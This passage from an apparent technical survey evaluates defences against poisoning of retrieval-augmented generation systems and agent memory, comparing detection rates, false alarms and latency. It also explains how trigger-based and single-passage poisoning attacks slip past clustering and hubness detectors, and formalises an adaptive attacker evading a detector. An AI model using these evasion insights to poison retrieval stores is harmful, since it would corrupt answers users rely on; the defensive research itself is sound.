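Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the query, and masking one segment lowers it to 0.55, while masking any other segment makes almost no difference. With δ = 0.05, RAGMask removes that segment, and the passage is ranked with a similarity of about 0.55. RAGMask doesn't classify passages as poisoned or clean, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. However, good passages can lose important words and drop out of the results.

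Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four attacks on two question sets with four retrievers. All the attacks make an irrelevant document retrievable for a known question, and none uses a trigger phrase. Two use the retriever's gradients to search for effective tokens, one inserts the question into the document, and one trains a language model to paraphrase the document so that it matches the question.

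Without a defence, the system retrieved a poisoned document for 10% to 95% of the questions, depending on the combination. With RAGMask, the rate was at most 9% in all 32 combinations. The share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one correct document fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. For example, it fell from 78% to 69% with Contriever on Natural Questions.

Those two sets of results don't describe the same operating point, because the attack tests masked ten tokens at a time and the tests of correct retrieval masked one. A smaller experiment on financial questions reports both rates for the same settings, using the paraphrasing attack:

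| Drop that leads to removal (δ) | Correct retrieved, m = 10 | Poison retrieved, m = 10 | Correct retrieved, m = 25 | Poison retrieved, m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% | 71% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% | 74% | 57% |

Without RAGMask, the retrieval rates were 74% for correct documents and 95% for poisoned ones. Masking 25 tokens with δ = 0.05 looks like the best compromise, since it lowers the rate for correct documents by only three points. Longer masks probably help because the paraphrasing attack spreads its influence over many words, so masking a few changes little.

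In the last row, the rate for poison fell from 95% to 57%, which is puzzling because RAGMask should have removed almost nothing. A similarity rarely drops by 0.5 when a short segment disappears, and the rate for correct documents didn't change, as expected. Some of the reported protection may therefore come from a difference in how the team measured the two rates, not from masking.

RAGMask also can't stop a false passage that is actually relevant to the query. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that puts Mount Everest in Spain. This document is close to a question about Everest's location for the same reason a correct one is, and they argue that only a defence at the generation stage can deal with it.

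The method has some promise against trigger attacks. If a few tokens in the passage respond to the trigger, masking them should sharply lower the passage's similarity to a triggered query. But when the trigger is a product name, masking that name would also lower the scores of clean passages about the product. And if an AgentPoison attacker has planted enough records to fill the enlarged set of results, reranking can't bring in a clean one.

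### Passages that are close to everything

Some attacks target many unrelated queries at once. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of far more queries than the rest, which is called hubness. Hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can also craft a document to be one. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe periodic scans of the index as the prevailing defence and instead propose controlling hubs when documents enter the store.

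Cisco has released an open-source scanner of this kind, and Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, explain how it works. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries against the stored index and counts how often each document appears in the top k, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then converts each document's rate h into a score:

z = (h − median) / MAD

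The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the documents' rates and the median rate. Implementations often multiply it by a constant. Medians are useful here because a few extreme hubs would inflate the mean and standard deviation, making those hubs look less extreme.

A second score measures how evenly a document's hits are spread across subjects. The scanner groups the queries into clusters and computes the entropy of the document's hits across them, scaled so that 0 means all hits come from one cluster and 1 means an even spread. Hubs crafted to attract every kind of query averaged 0.92, while hubs aimed at one topic averaged 0.06.

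Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections with about 5,000 items, and five in a financial text collection of similar size. The scanner's ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten image hubs. In the text collection, the five highest-scoring items were the five hubs. However, the attack optimised embeddings directly, and an attacker who has to write actual text may not be able to produce such extreme hubs.

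They also scanned a million clean passages from web search results to see how high these score. The 99.9th percentile was 5.0, and none of the 1,000 highest-scoring passages reached 10, while the planted hubs scored 13 to 17. Those hubs came from the smaller collections, so this isn't quite a test of finding one hub among a million passages. Cisco's announcement, *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* (Chang, Habler and Narajala), recommends scanning any flagged document for malicious content.

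### Why a triggered passage may not look like a hub

A passage designed to be retrieved only when a query contains a trigger is almost the opposite of a hub. In a scan with 10,000 queries and k = 20, the average document in a store of 5,000 appears 40 times, while a strong hub might appear thousands of times. BadRAG's ten planted passages together ranked first for only 0.15% of ordinary queries under Contriever. In such a scan, that would be 15 queries, or one or two per passage. The passages would also appear at some lower ranks, but they would not stand out. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with very low hub rates may escape the scanner.

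In one experiment, the team planted ten hubs aimed at a single topic alongside 15 harmless hubs that matched queries on many topics. In a scan of all topics, none of the planted hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items. When the team restricted the queries to the targeted topic, the scanner found all ten.

A trigger is like a very narrow topic, so the same approach could work if the defender knew which queries to select. For everyday triggers, an operator could group logged queries by the names and products they mention, then look for a passage that is retrieved for nearly every query in one group and almost never outside it. Phantom's document should fit that description, since the retriever returned it for at least 89% of triggered queries. Some clean passages, such as a product's main help page, would also fit, though the retriever should not return a help page when the rest of the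 query is about something else.

An optimised trigger like AgentPoison's wouldn't be on any list of names and products. It would appear in the query log only after the attacker started using it, and an operator would then need enough triggered queries to recognise them as a group.

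## Experiments that look for groups among the retrieved passages

Spectral analysis, which the South Dakota thesis tested, works when planted passages that support the same false answer lie closer together than clean passages do. Four other retrieval-time defences also rely on this difference, but they find and handle the groups in other ways.

None of them needs to know the trigger, but trigger attacks don't always provide a group to find.

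### How tightly planted passages cluster

*GuardRAG* compared the retrieved passages for 900 queries, 100 for each combination of three target-question attacks and three question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO). For 896 queries, the poisoned passages were closer to each other on average than to the clean passages retrieved with them.

A detector also needs poisoned passages to be closer to each other than clean passages are. They were, but how much closer depended on the attack. On Natural Questions, the average distance between the unit-length embeddings of two clean passages was 0.68, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.77. The similarity was about 0.97 for PoisonCraft's passages and about 0.93 for black-box PoisonedRAG, where the attacker doesn't know the retriever. It was lower, about 0.86, for white-box PoisonedRAG, which optimises each passage against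 the retriever. All four exceptions among the 900 cases came from white-box PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO.

The gap can look much larger with another encoder. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) report an average similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages on MS MARCO and 0.309 between clean ones. Their clean passages may have been unusually varied, since each question came with one correct passage and several only loosely related to it.

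### GuardRAG step by step

GuardRAG first retrieves twice as many passages as the system needs, so ten when k is 5. If two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then embeds the remaining passages with BGE-Large, whichever encoder the retriever uses.

GuardRAG then chooses a clustering threshold τ for the query. It computes each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets τ to the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values.

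In one example from the paper, a user asks what honour a football organisation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five planted passages say he was the world's best defender, although he was a goalkeeper. Their nearest-neighbour distances are between 0.32 and 0.36, while those of the other five passages are between 0.61 and 0.95. The largest gap runs from 0.362 to 0.611, so τ is 0.486.

GuardRAG then merges the two closest groups of passages, starting with each passage on its own, and repeats this until the smallest average distance between groups exceeds τ. In the example, the five poisoned passages merge and the others stay separate. Each cluster C with at least three passages gets a score:

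S(C) = cos(q, μ) × log(|C| + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here q is the query's embedding, μ is the centre of the cluster, |C| is the number of passages in it, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a large, tight cluster close to the query. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score and passes the remaining passages to the language model.

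There is no minimum score. If any cluster of three or more exists, GuardRAG removes one, even when nothing is poisoned. False alarms therefore depend mostly on τ, and to limit them GuardRAG forms no clusters when τ exceeds 0.702. This cap is 80% of the average distance between clean passages in a separate set of 300 queries. (That average was 0.877, but the clean passages in the attack tests were only 0.65 to 0.68 apart, which would give a cap of about 0.53.)

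The table gives the results with five planted passages per question. Attack success is the average over six language models.

| Attack | Question set | Attack success | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 4.0% | 100% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Natural Questions | 0.8% | 100% | 6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | MS MARCO | 8.0% | 95% | 10% |
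| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 6.0% | 99% | 1% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Natural Questions | 5.7% | 98% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | MS MARCO | 16.2% | 87% | 8% |
| PoisonCraft | HotpotQA | 2.2% | 99% | 0% |
| PoisonCraft | Natural Questions | 4.5% | 98% | 0% |
| PoisonCraft | MS MARCO | 2.7% | 99% | 1% |

Without a defence, the black-box attack succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama-2-13B but only 23% to 40% with GPT-4o, so the low averages are partly due to the stronger models. The detection rates are still very good for a method that needs no training. GuardRAG did worse with a fixed threshold of τ = 0.6, detecting 83% to 89% of the poisoned passages with a false-alarm rate of 8% to 24%.

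Retrieving more passages mainly improves answer accuracy. In a test with three planted passages, clustering five retrieved passages cut attack success from 76% to 8%, but accuracy was only 60%, presumably because few passages were left. With ten retrieved passages, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%.

### TrustRAG's two clusters

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler first stage. It splits the retrieved passages into two clusters with the K-means algorithm and treats the denser one as suspicious. Since one cluster will always be denser, the filter also measures how much wording that cluster's passages share. A cluster that mixes a poisoned passage with clean ones should have little overlap, so the filter keeps it.

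The table shows how this stage performed by itself against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with k = 5. The attack success rates are for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged passages that are poisoned, and its maximum is 100. The last two columns show results with BGE embeddings.

| Planted passages | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, stage one | F1 | Clean passages kept |
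|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 98.1 | – |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 90.8 | 92.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 96.9 | 93.0% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 89.5 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 3.0 | 86.3% |
| 0 | – | – | – | 87.6% |

The filter works well with two or more planted passages and fails almost completely with one. If the F1 score pools all the queries, the last two columns imply that the filter caught about 2% of lone poisoned passages while discarding 14% of clean ones. A filter that catches so few can hardly have caused the drop in attack success from 73% to 50%, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt.

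Zhou and colleagues chose this behaviour. Without the word-overlap check, F1 for a lone passage rose to 27.5, but the filter kept only 51.5% of the clean passages. They leave lone passages to TrustRAG's second stage, where the language model compares the passages with its internal knowledge. With both stages, attack success for one planted passage was 9%.

### RAGDefender's estimate of how many passages are poisoned

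Kim, Lee and Koo's RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned and then identifies them. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the passages into two clusters and finds the five most important words across all of them. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it treats the larger cluster as poisoned. Otherwise, it treats the smaller one as poisoned. The estimate, N, is the number of passages in that cluster.

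RAGDefender then takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, where N is the estimated number of poisoned passages, because N poisoned passages would form that many pairs. For each passage, it adds up the squared similarities of the selected pairs that include it, and it removes the N passages with the highest totals. This second step can correct mistakes in the clustering. On Natural Questions, with 30 planted passages and five clean ones, attack success averaged 34% with the first step alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both.

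(For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender estimates N by counting the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above typical values for the set.)

The main results come from tests with far more poisoned passages than clean ones, 20 to five. RAGDefender cut attack success on Natural Questions from 89% to 2% for Google's Gemini. It detected 94% of the poisoned passages, and its average estimate of N was 21.4. If those averages come from the same runs, it removed about 18.8 poisoned passages and 2.6 clean ones per question, a false-alarm rate of about 52%. The correct passage must usually have survived, since GPT-4o still answered 73% of the questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack.

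### PRA-RAG keeps the consensus

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a group of passages to keep. It normally retrieves eight passages (K = 8) and considers all 56 subsets of three (n = 3). It joins the three embeddings in each subset into one long vector and measures the angles between these vectors. For each subset, it finds the radius around the vector that takes in more than half of all the subsets, then picks the subset with the smallest radius. The language model receives a weighted average of the three chosen embeddings instead of the passages' text.

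This works only if most subsets are free of poison. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ε for the number of poisoned passages, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

If one of the eight passages is poisoned, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 subsets are clean and the condition fails. The main tests used a nominal poisoning rate of 20%, which rounds down to one passage in eight, the most the condition allows.

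Those tests used four target-question attacks, and attack success was at most 9% for every combination of attack, question set and language model. For PoisonedRAG with the Mistral-7B model on Natural Questions, attack success fell from 46% to 1%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 61% to 60%.

When Tan and colleagues gave the model the text of the three chosen passages, attack success was 9%. A random choice of three from eight would include the poisoned passage 37.5% of the time, so choosing the subset probably helps. Averaging the embeddings also seems to provide some of the protection.

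PRA-RAG also bounds how far poisoning can move the averaged representation. The shift is at most 3R̂, where R̂ is the radius around the chosen subset that contains enough subsets to leave a majority even after discounting every subset that could include poison. With one poisoned passage among eight, this radius must contain 50 of the 56 subsets.

The average bounds under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. The higher values rule out very little, because passages on unrelated subjects are usually no more than about 90 degrees apart. The bound also applies only to the embedding, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. To show that the chosen subset is clean, the paper has to assume that every subset containing poison lies outside a region that holds most of the clean ones, and an attacker would try to violate that assumption.

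### How many passages a trigger brings in

The three main trigger attacks differ in how large a group they could give a detector to find.

In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues planted 20 poisoned records for the driving agent, four for the question-answering agent and two for the health-records agent. Their strict measure counts a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved record is poisoned. The health-records agent's retrievals met this measure at least 96.7% of the time, so it can't have been retrieving more than two records per query.

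GuardRAG would never flag two planted records as a cluster, because its minimum cluster size is three. It would have a better chance of catching four, provided that doubling the number of retrieved records brings in some clean ones for comparison. The driving agent's 20 planted records might fill even the doubled set. GuardRAG would then either remove everything or leave some poisoned records behind, since it removes only one cluster.

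None of the papers on these four defences tests AgentPoison. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) suggests one way round the lack of clean records, which is to cluster the whole store before choosing the top k and remove documents that lie too close to a cluster's centre. But the driving agent's memory holds about 23,000 records, and K-means would need many clusters to isolate 20 of them.

The original Phantom attack plants only one document, so there is no group to detect. In the GMTP experiments, the attacker planted five documents. Nearly all of them reached the top five under Contriever, but under the dense passage retriever the top five would often not contain a group of three.

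Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender on Phantom and found attack success rates of 3% when the attacker wanted a refusal and 5% when the attacker wanted a biased opinion. But they planted twice as many poisoned passages as there were clean ones, which works out to four poisoned and two clean. These are much easier to detect than Phantom's single poisoned document.

Several of BadRAG's ten passages probably reach the top k together, because many of them share the same triggers. We can't tell from the published success rate how many are retrieved together, because one retrieved passage is enough for a success.

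### Why a lone passage is hard to find

When only one retrieved passage is poisoned, the tightest group is likely to be clean. A detector that removes tight groups may then remove the evidence against the attacker's claim.

Suppose a query about a product retrieves nine news reports that all follow the same press release, plus one poisoned passage. The reports have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.7 to the poisoned passage. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.45 for each report and 0.77 for the poisoned passage, so GuardRAG sets τ to 0.61, which is below its cap. The nine reports merge into one cluster, which GuardRAG removes, so the model receives only the poisoned passage.

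RAGDefender has a similar problem with questions that a single passage can answer. It always splits the passages into two clusters, so N is at least 1. When N is 1, it examines only the most similar pair of passages and removes one of them. The poisoned passage stays unless it is in that pair. Kim, Lee and Koo report that a single planted passage succeeded 20% of the time on HotpotQA, where RAGDefender uses its other way of estimating N. They don't report the success rate without the defense on the same test, so it's hard to say how much the filter helped.

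PRA-RAG should handle a lone poisoned passage better, because it keeps the consensus and its main tests had exactly one poisoned passage. That makes it the most promising of the four against Phantom, although nobody has reported testing it against that attack. It would be useless against AgentPoison whenever the attack supplies every retrieved passage, because all the subsets would be poisoned.

### Honest agreement looks like coordination

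Several legitimate sources that agree can form a tight cluster too. *GuardRAG* tests this problem directly. When the retrieved passages were clean but included paraphrases of one another, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 passages per query as suspicious clusters, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies did not reduce accuracy, because the first step keeps only one of them.

In another example from *GuardRAG*, this happens during an attack. A user asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages name the wrong county and four clean ones name the right one. All nine are so similar that they form a single cluster, which GuardRAG removes. The only passage left is an advertisement for flats. The model still gives the right answer, presumably from memory, but relying on memory wouldn't work for a question about a company's internal files.

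The problem seems to be worst on MS MARCO, perhaps because many web pages answer the same common questions. GuardRAG's false-alarm rate for black-box PoisonedRAG was highest there, and TrustRAG's first stage discarded a third of the clean passages when there was no attack. On MS MARCO, black-box PoisonedRAG's passages were also closer to the clean passages than the clean passages were to each other.

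An operator who doesn't know how many passages the attacker planted can't tell from the embeddings alone whether to remove the tightest group, as GuardRAG does, or trust the consensus, as PRA-RAG does. Knowing where the passages came from would help, since four passages that agree are better evidence if they come from independent publishers than if the same account uploaded them all.

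## Time costs at retrieval

A detector that runs between retrieval and generation delays every query, including the great majority whose results contain no poison. The published methods take from under a millisecond to more than seven seconds per query. Most of that difference comes from whether a detector can reuse vectors the system already has or must run a model over the passages again.

### What the system can compute in advance

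A passage's vector length doesn't depend on the query, so the system can compute it once, when the passage enters the store, and look it up at retrieval. The same is true of any score that compares a passage with a fixed reference, such as Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance, DRS, the distance to the nearest clean passages, a trained classifier's odds or a fitted density ratio. At four bytes each, the scores of 21 million passages take up 84 MB, and looking up ten of them takes almost no time.

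Precomputed scores can't reflect the query, though. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built MemPoison, a benchmark of 1,227 cases of poisoned agent memory that is separate from the attack of the same name. Checks at storage stopped many attacks that rely on a single harmful record, but were unreliable against records that do harm only in combination or only once a trigger appears.

A score that uses the live query can't be computed until the query arrives, but it may take little extra work then. The retriever has already computed each passage's similarity to the query, so a filter on that similarity adds almost no time. RAGMask embeds every passage again with one segment masked at a time, which would add much more time if done at retrieval. However, the masked embeddings don't depend on the query, so the system could compute them in advance. For a passage of 130 tokens and masks of ten tokens,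 it could store 13 extra vectors per passage and compute only inner products at retrieval.

GuardRAG, TrustRAG, RAGDefender and PRA-RAG compare the retrieved passages with each other, so the comparison can't start until the system has run the query. The system can still compute and store the passages' vectors in advance. GuardRAG uses BGE-Large, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so storing one for each of 21 million passages would take about 86 GB.

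### When stored scores go out of date

Changing the encoder invalidates all the old scores, so the operator has to embed the whole store again, refit the mean and covariance, and set a new threshold. Retrieval needs the new embeddings anyway, so the detector adds little time unless it uses its own encoder.

A drifting reference set takes less time to deal with. If the operator adds a year of new documents to the clean set, the mean and covariance change, and so does every Mahalanobis score, but the passage vectors stay the same. Rescoring 21 million passages takes about 12 trillion multiply-adds, or about a minute on a desktop processor that does 200 billion a second (an assumed but plausible speed). Embedding them again on that processor would take about two weeks.

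MemSAD's reference is a list of recent queries, so it drifts all the time. Gowda derives how many queries to keep. A short list gives a noisy threshold and a long one gives a stale threshold, and the best length is proportional to

(σ / Δ)^(2/3)

where σ is the spread of the scores and Δ is how far the typical score drifts with each query. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best list is a quarter as long, and the bound on the threshold's error doubles. Keeping the scores of stored entries up to date needn't cost much, because a retriever that searches exhaustively computes every entry's similarity to each new query anyway.

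Large indexes often store compressed vectors that only approximate the originals, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies the approximation errors in directions where clean passages barely vary. An operator can avoid this by computing the scores before compressing the vectors. Otherwise, the operator needs to refit the mean, covariance and threshold on the compressed vectors.

### Counting the operations

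If the system hasn't stored the scores, it has to compute them for the k passages it retrieves. The table lists the number of multiply-adds for k = 10 and vectors of d = 768 dimensions, assuming the vectors are already available.

| Score | Multiply-adds | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length, or a linear classifier | kd | 7,680 |
| Similarities between all pairs, for clustering | k(k − 1)d / 2 | 34,560 |
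| Shift along the 50 lowest-variance axes | 50kd | 384,000 |
| Direct density ratio with 100 bumps | 100kd | 768,000 |
| Mahalanobis distance | kd(d + 1) | 5.9 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, one class | 2kd(d + 1) | 11.8 million |
| Nearest neighbours among 10,000 clean passages | 10,000kd | 76.8 million |

To compute Mahalanobis distance, the detector multiplies each centred vector by the 768 × 768 inverse covariance matrix (589,824 multiply-adds) and then takes an inner product (768 more). The matrix occupies 2.4 MB in single precision, small enough to stay in a modern processor's cache. Because the matrix is symmetric, the detector can replace it with a triangular factor and halve both the arithmetic and the memory.

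Only the nearest-neighbour count's running time depends on the number of reference passages. If the reference is a whole store of 21 million passages, an exhaustive search for ten passages would need about 160 billion multiply-adds. Approximate indexes avoid most of that work. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), increasing the number of documents from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the 95th percentile of retrieval time by only 87% in the standard set-up.

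Clustering ten passages takes little time, but PRA-RAG compares subsets of passages, and the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of passages. Eight passages give 56 subsets of three and 1,540 pairs of subsets. Twenty passages would give 1,140 subsets and about 650,000 pairs.

### Measured times

Kumar and Sahaym timed their ten defences on one desktop processor, an AMD Ryzen 7 5700G with 16 threads, without a graphics card. Each query returned ten passages, represented as 384-dimensional vectors, and each mean time covers at least 4,400 queries.

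| Defence | What it examines | Mean time per query |
|---|---|---|
| DRS | Embeddings | 0.37 ms |
| Duplicate filter | Exact copies and very similar embeddings | 0.42 ms |
| Trained scorer | Embeddings and simple text features | 6.3 ms |
| RAGDefender | Groups of embeddings and shared words | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of embeddings and shared wording | 125 ms |
| RAGuard | Predictability of the text, similarity to the query | 487 ms |
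| Perplexity filter | Predictability of the text | 503 ms |
| Contradiction check | Every pair of passages | 7,258 ms |

Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the trained scorer took 6.3 ms with one threshold and 11.9 ms with another, even though the score was the same. The large differences are informative, but they don't correspond to differences in accuracy. DRS was the fastest defence but missed most of the poisoned passages.

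RAGDefender's measured running time depends heavily on the set-up. Kim, Lee and Koo used an Intel i9-10900X workstation and measured 774 ms per question, about 40 times as long as Kumar and Sahaym did. Their measured time barely changed across six language models, so it presumably excludes writing the answer. The encoder probably explains much of the gap between the two measurements. The original paper describes a far larger encoder than MiniLM, the small one Kumar and Sahaym used. MiniLM was also their retriever, so their version may have reused existing vectors.

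Kim, Lee and Koo also timed two defences that run a language model over the passages. Discern-and-Answer, which looks for conflicts between passages, took 1.19 seconds. RobustRAG, which runs the model on each passage separately, averaged 9.55 seconds and ranged from 2.3 to 23.4 seconds depending on the model.

MemSAD runs when an agent stores a memory, so it adds time to each new entry. Gowda measured 0.8 ms per entry on an Apple M-series computer when comparing it with 20 recent queries, using 384-dimensional embeddings. The comparison takes only 7,680 multiply-adds, so most of that time must be software overhead. Asking GPT-4o-mini whether an entry was malicious took about 1.2 seconds.

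Either speed is tolerable for an agent that saves a few memories a day. Checking a store of 21 million passages one at a time would take under five hours at 0.8 ms each, but more than nine months at 1.2 seconds each.

### Why reading the text again costs so much

An encoder uses nearly every weight in its layers in one multiply-add per token. An encoder with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, like those in dense passage retrieval, has about 85 million such weights, so encoding a 130-token passage takes about 11 billion multiply-adds. Encoding ten such passages takes 110 billion, nearly 19,000 times the 5.9 million needed to compute their Mahalanobis distances.

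On a processor that does 200 billion multiply-adds a second, embedding the ten passages would take about 0.55 seconds. The perplexity filter's measured time is close to that, as expected, because the smallest version of its language model, GPT-2, has layers of the same size as the embedding model's.

The contradiction check processes even more text. Ten passages form 45 pairs, each twice as long as a single passage, so the model processes nine times as much text as the perplexity filter does, or 18 times as much if it takes each pair in both orders. The measured time was 14 times as long as the filter's.

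The same arithmetic is a strong reason to store a second set of vectors. BGE-Large has about 300 million weights in its layers, so embedding GuardRAG's ten passages after retrieval would take about two seconds on such a processor, though much less on a graphics card. With stored vectors, comparing every pair of passages takes about 46,000 multiply-adds.

### Compared with retrieval and generation

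Plain retrieval took 30 ms per query in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and averaged 46 ms in *ShopEase* (2026), a customer-support system. DRS would add about 1% to either time, and RAGDefender, which takes 19 ms, would add roughly 50%.

Many systems already rerank retrieved passages with a cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and each passage together. Adding one raised the time per query from 0.03 to 0.88 seconds in *Question Decomposition*, and the two *ShopEase* configurations with a cross-encoder averaged 142 and 249 ms. Operators who accept that delay for better ranking might accept a similar one for security.

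Generation usually takes much longer than retrieval. In *CourseTimeQA* (2025), which answers questions about lecture videos on an A100 graphics card, median times were 0.09 seconds for retrieval, 0.14 for reranking and 1.27 for generation. In *FARSIQA* (2025), a system that sends several requests to its model per question, the model's computation took 84% of the response time and managing retrieval took 4%.

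Total response times vary widely, and so does the relative delay a detector adds. A fast system in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) answered in 348 ms on average, using the model gpt-oss-120b. The baseline for an enterprise assistant in *EvidenT* (2026) took about 10 seconds. The table adds Kumar and Sahaym's times to each of these, but the totals are only a rough guide because the hardware differs.

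| Defence | Added to a 348 ms answer | Added to a 10-second answer |
|---|---|---|
| DRS | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 0.2% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 36% | 1.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 145% | 5% |
| Contradiction check | 2,086% | 73% |

Removing passages can also offset some of the time a filter adds. According to *CacheClip* (2025), prompts in working RAG systems typically contain 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, most of them from retrieved passages, and the model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word.

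Operators often set latency limits for the slowest few per cent of requests rather than for the average. In the 348 ms system, the 95th percentile was 433 ms and the slowest of 50 requests took 1,423 ms. If the limit were 500 ms at the 95th percentile, a detector with a constant running time could take up to 67 ms. DRS and RAGDefender would fit easily, but TrustRAG's first stage would not.

A detector's running time can vary, but Kumar and Sahaym report only means. Steps that run a model can occasionally be very slow. In *ShopEase*, the slowest search took just under a second without a cross-encoder and 18.1 seconds with one. An operator should therefore time a detector on the system's own traffic before relying on an average.

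### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap score on every passage and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower judge. If the cheap score takes c₁ per query, the judge takes c₂ per passage, and the cheap score sends on a share f of the k passages, the average added time is

c₁ + k f c₂

In Gowda's test, GPT-4o-mini took 1.2 seconds to judge each passage, so judging ten passages one after another would take 12 seconds. If DRS, which takes 0.37 ms, screened the passages first and sent only 5% of them to the judge, the average judging time for ten passages would fall to 0.6 seconds.

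The slowest requests improve much less. With ten passages per query and independent errors, a 5% rate means that 40% of queries send at least one passage to the judge, which adds at least 1.2 seconds to each of those queries. For 95% of queries to skip the judge, the cheap score could send on only about 0.5% of passages. At that threshold, it would probably miss more poisoned passages, and those would never reach the judge.

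Running several checks on everything is slower still. Kumar and Sahaym cite a published time of 16 to 19 seconds per query for TRIS, a defence that applies clustering, a language-model judge and a trigger filter in series.

### MemShield's saving depends on the traffic

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, describe a cascade for agent memory that runs at retrieval. Its first tier doesn't use embeddings at all. It looks at who wrote each retrieved entry, when, and in which context, and computes three numbers:

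- the share of pairs of entries written within a set time of each other
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- the largest share of entries with the same context tag

In the MemShield example, the agent retrieves four entries. One writer added three of them within four seconds, in the same session, and the fourth comes from an encyclopedia. A logistic model combines the three numbers (0.50, 0.50 and 0.75) into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without calling a language model.

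If the score is below the threshold, a language model estimates the probability that each of the four entries is poisoned, and MemShield flags the batch if the highest probability exceeds a second threshold. MemShield sets this second threshold using 30 clean batches, so that the judge's false-alarm rate should average at most 8.2%.

On average across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, MemShield caught 99% of poisoned batches with 67.8% fewer judge calls than judging every entry. Its false-alarm rate was 9.6%, compared with 8.2% for judging every entry, because its first tier adds false alarms.

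That saving probably wouldn't carry over to normal use. Deshmukh and Das write in their abstract that the judge handles borderline batches while clean ones pass through, but their published algorithm sends the judge every batch that the first tier doesn't flag. Clean batches therefore get the full check, and the saving comes from poisoned ones. Each test had 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones. If the first tier flags 99% of the poisoned batches and 5% of the clean ones, 61 of the 90 skip the judge, or 68%, which matches the reported figure.

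If only one batch in 1,000 were poisoned, the first tier would flag about 5% of batches, nearly all of them false alarms, and those batches would skip the judge. The other 95% would each need four judge calls. An operator could save far more time by dropping the judge, and the first tier alone also caught 99% of the poison in these tests. But all of that poison was coordinated, with at least two of the four entries planted together. MemShield isn't designed to catch a single triggered entry like Phantom's.

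### Rewriting memories in Mem0

None of the detector timings above comes from a service handling live traffic. The closest to a field test is Gowda's experiment with Mem0, a memory system for agents. Mem0 uses a language model to rewrite each entry before storing it, but does so to manage memories rather than to stop poisoning.

Gowda ran the same three attacks on Mem0 and on a plain vector store, each with 1,000 entries. AgentPoison's retrieval success rate was 100% on the plain store and zero on Mem0, because Mem0's rewriting removed the optimised trigger. MINJA's rate fell from 14% to zero. InjecMEM has no trigger for the rewriting to remove, and its rate fell only from 7% to 5%.

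Rewriting took about three seconds per entry, while saving an entry in the plain store took less than a millisecond. An agent can rewrite entries in the background after a conversation, so the user needn't wait. Rewriting 21 million passages one at a time would take about two years, and it might remove details that a reference collection needs to keep. Rewriting also works only when the trigger looks like something a summary would leave out. An everyday trigger such as a product name would probably survive, and so should the name-like triggers of the MemPoison attack.

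## Theory: what an attacker gives up by avoiding the detector

Most of the tests so far used attackers who ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the trigger or the passage to avoid it. Geometry alone determines part of what the attacker gives up by doing this, though it guarantees less than some published theorems suggest.

### The attacker's problem

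*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines trigger-based poisoning by the set of queries that activate the attack. To add a detector, write t for the trigger, p* for the planted passage, A(p*) for its anomaly score and τ for the detector's threshold. The attacker wants three conditions to hold for as many ordinary queries q as possible:

sim(q ⊕ t, p*) > s_k(q ⊕ t)

sim(q, p*) < s_k(q)

A(p*) ≤ τ

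The retriever then returns the passage when the query contains the trigger and not otherwise, and the detector lets it through.

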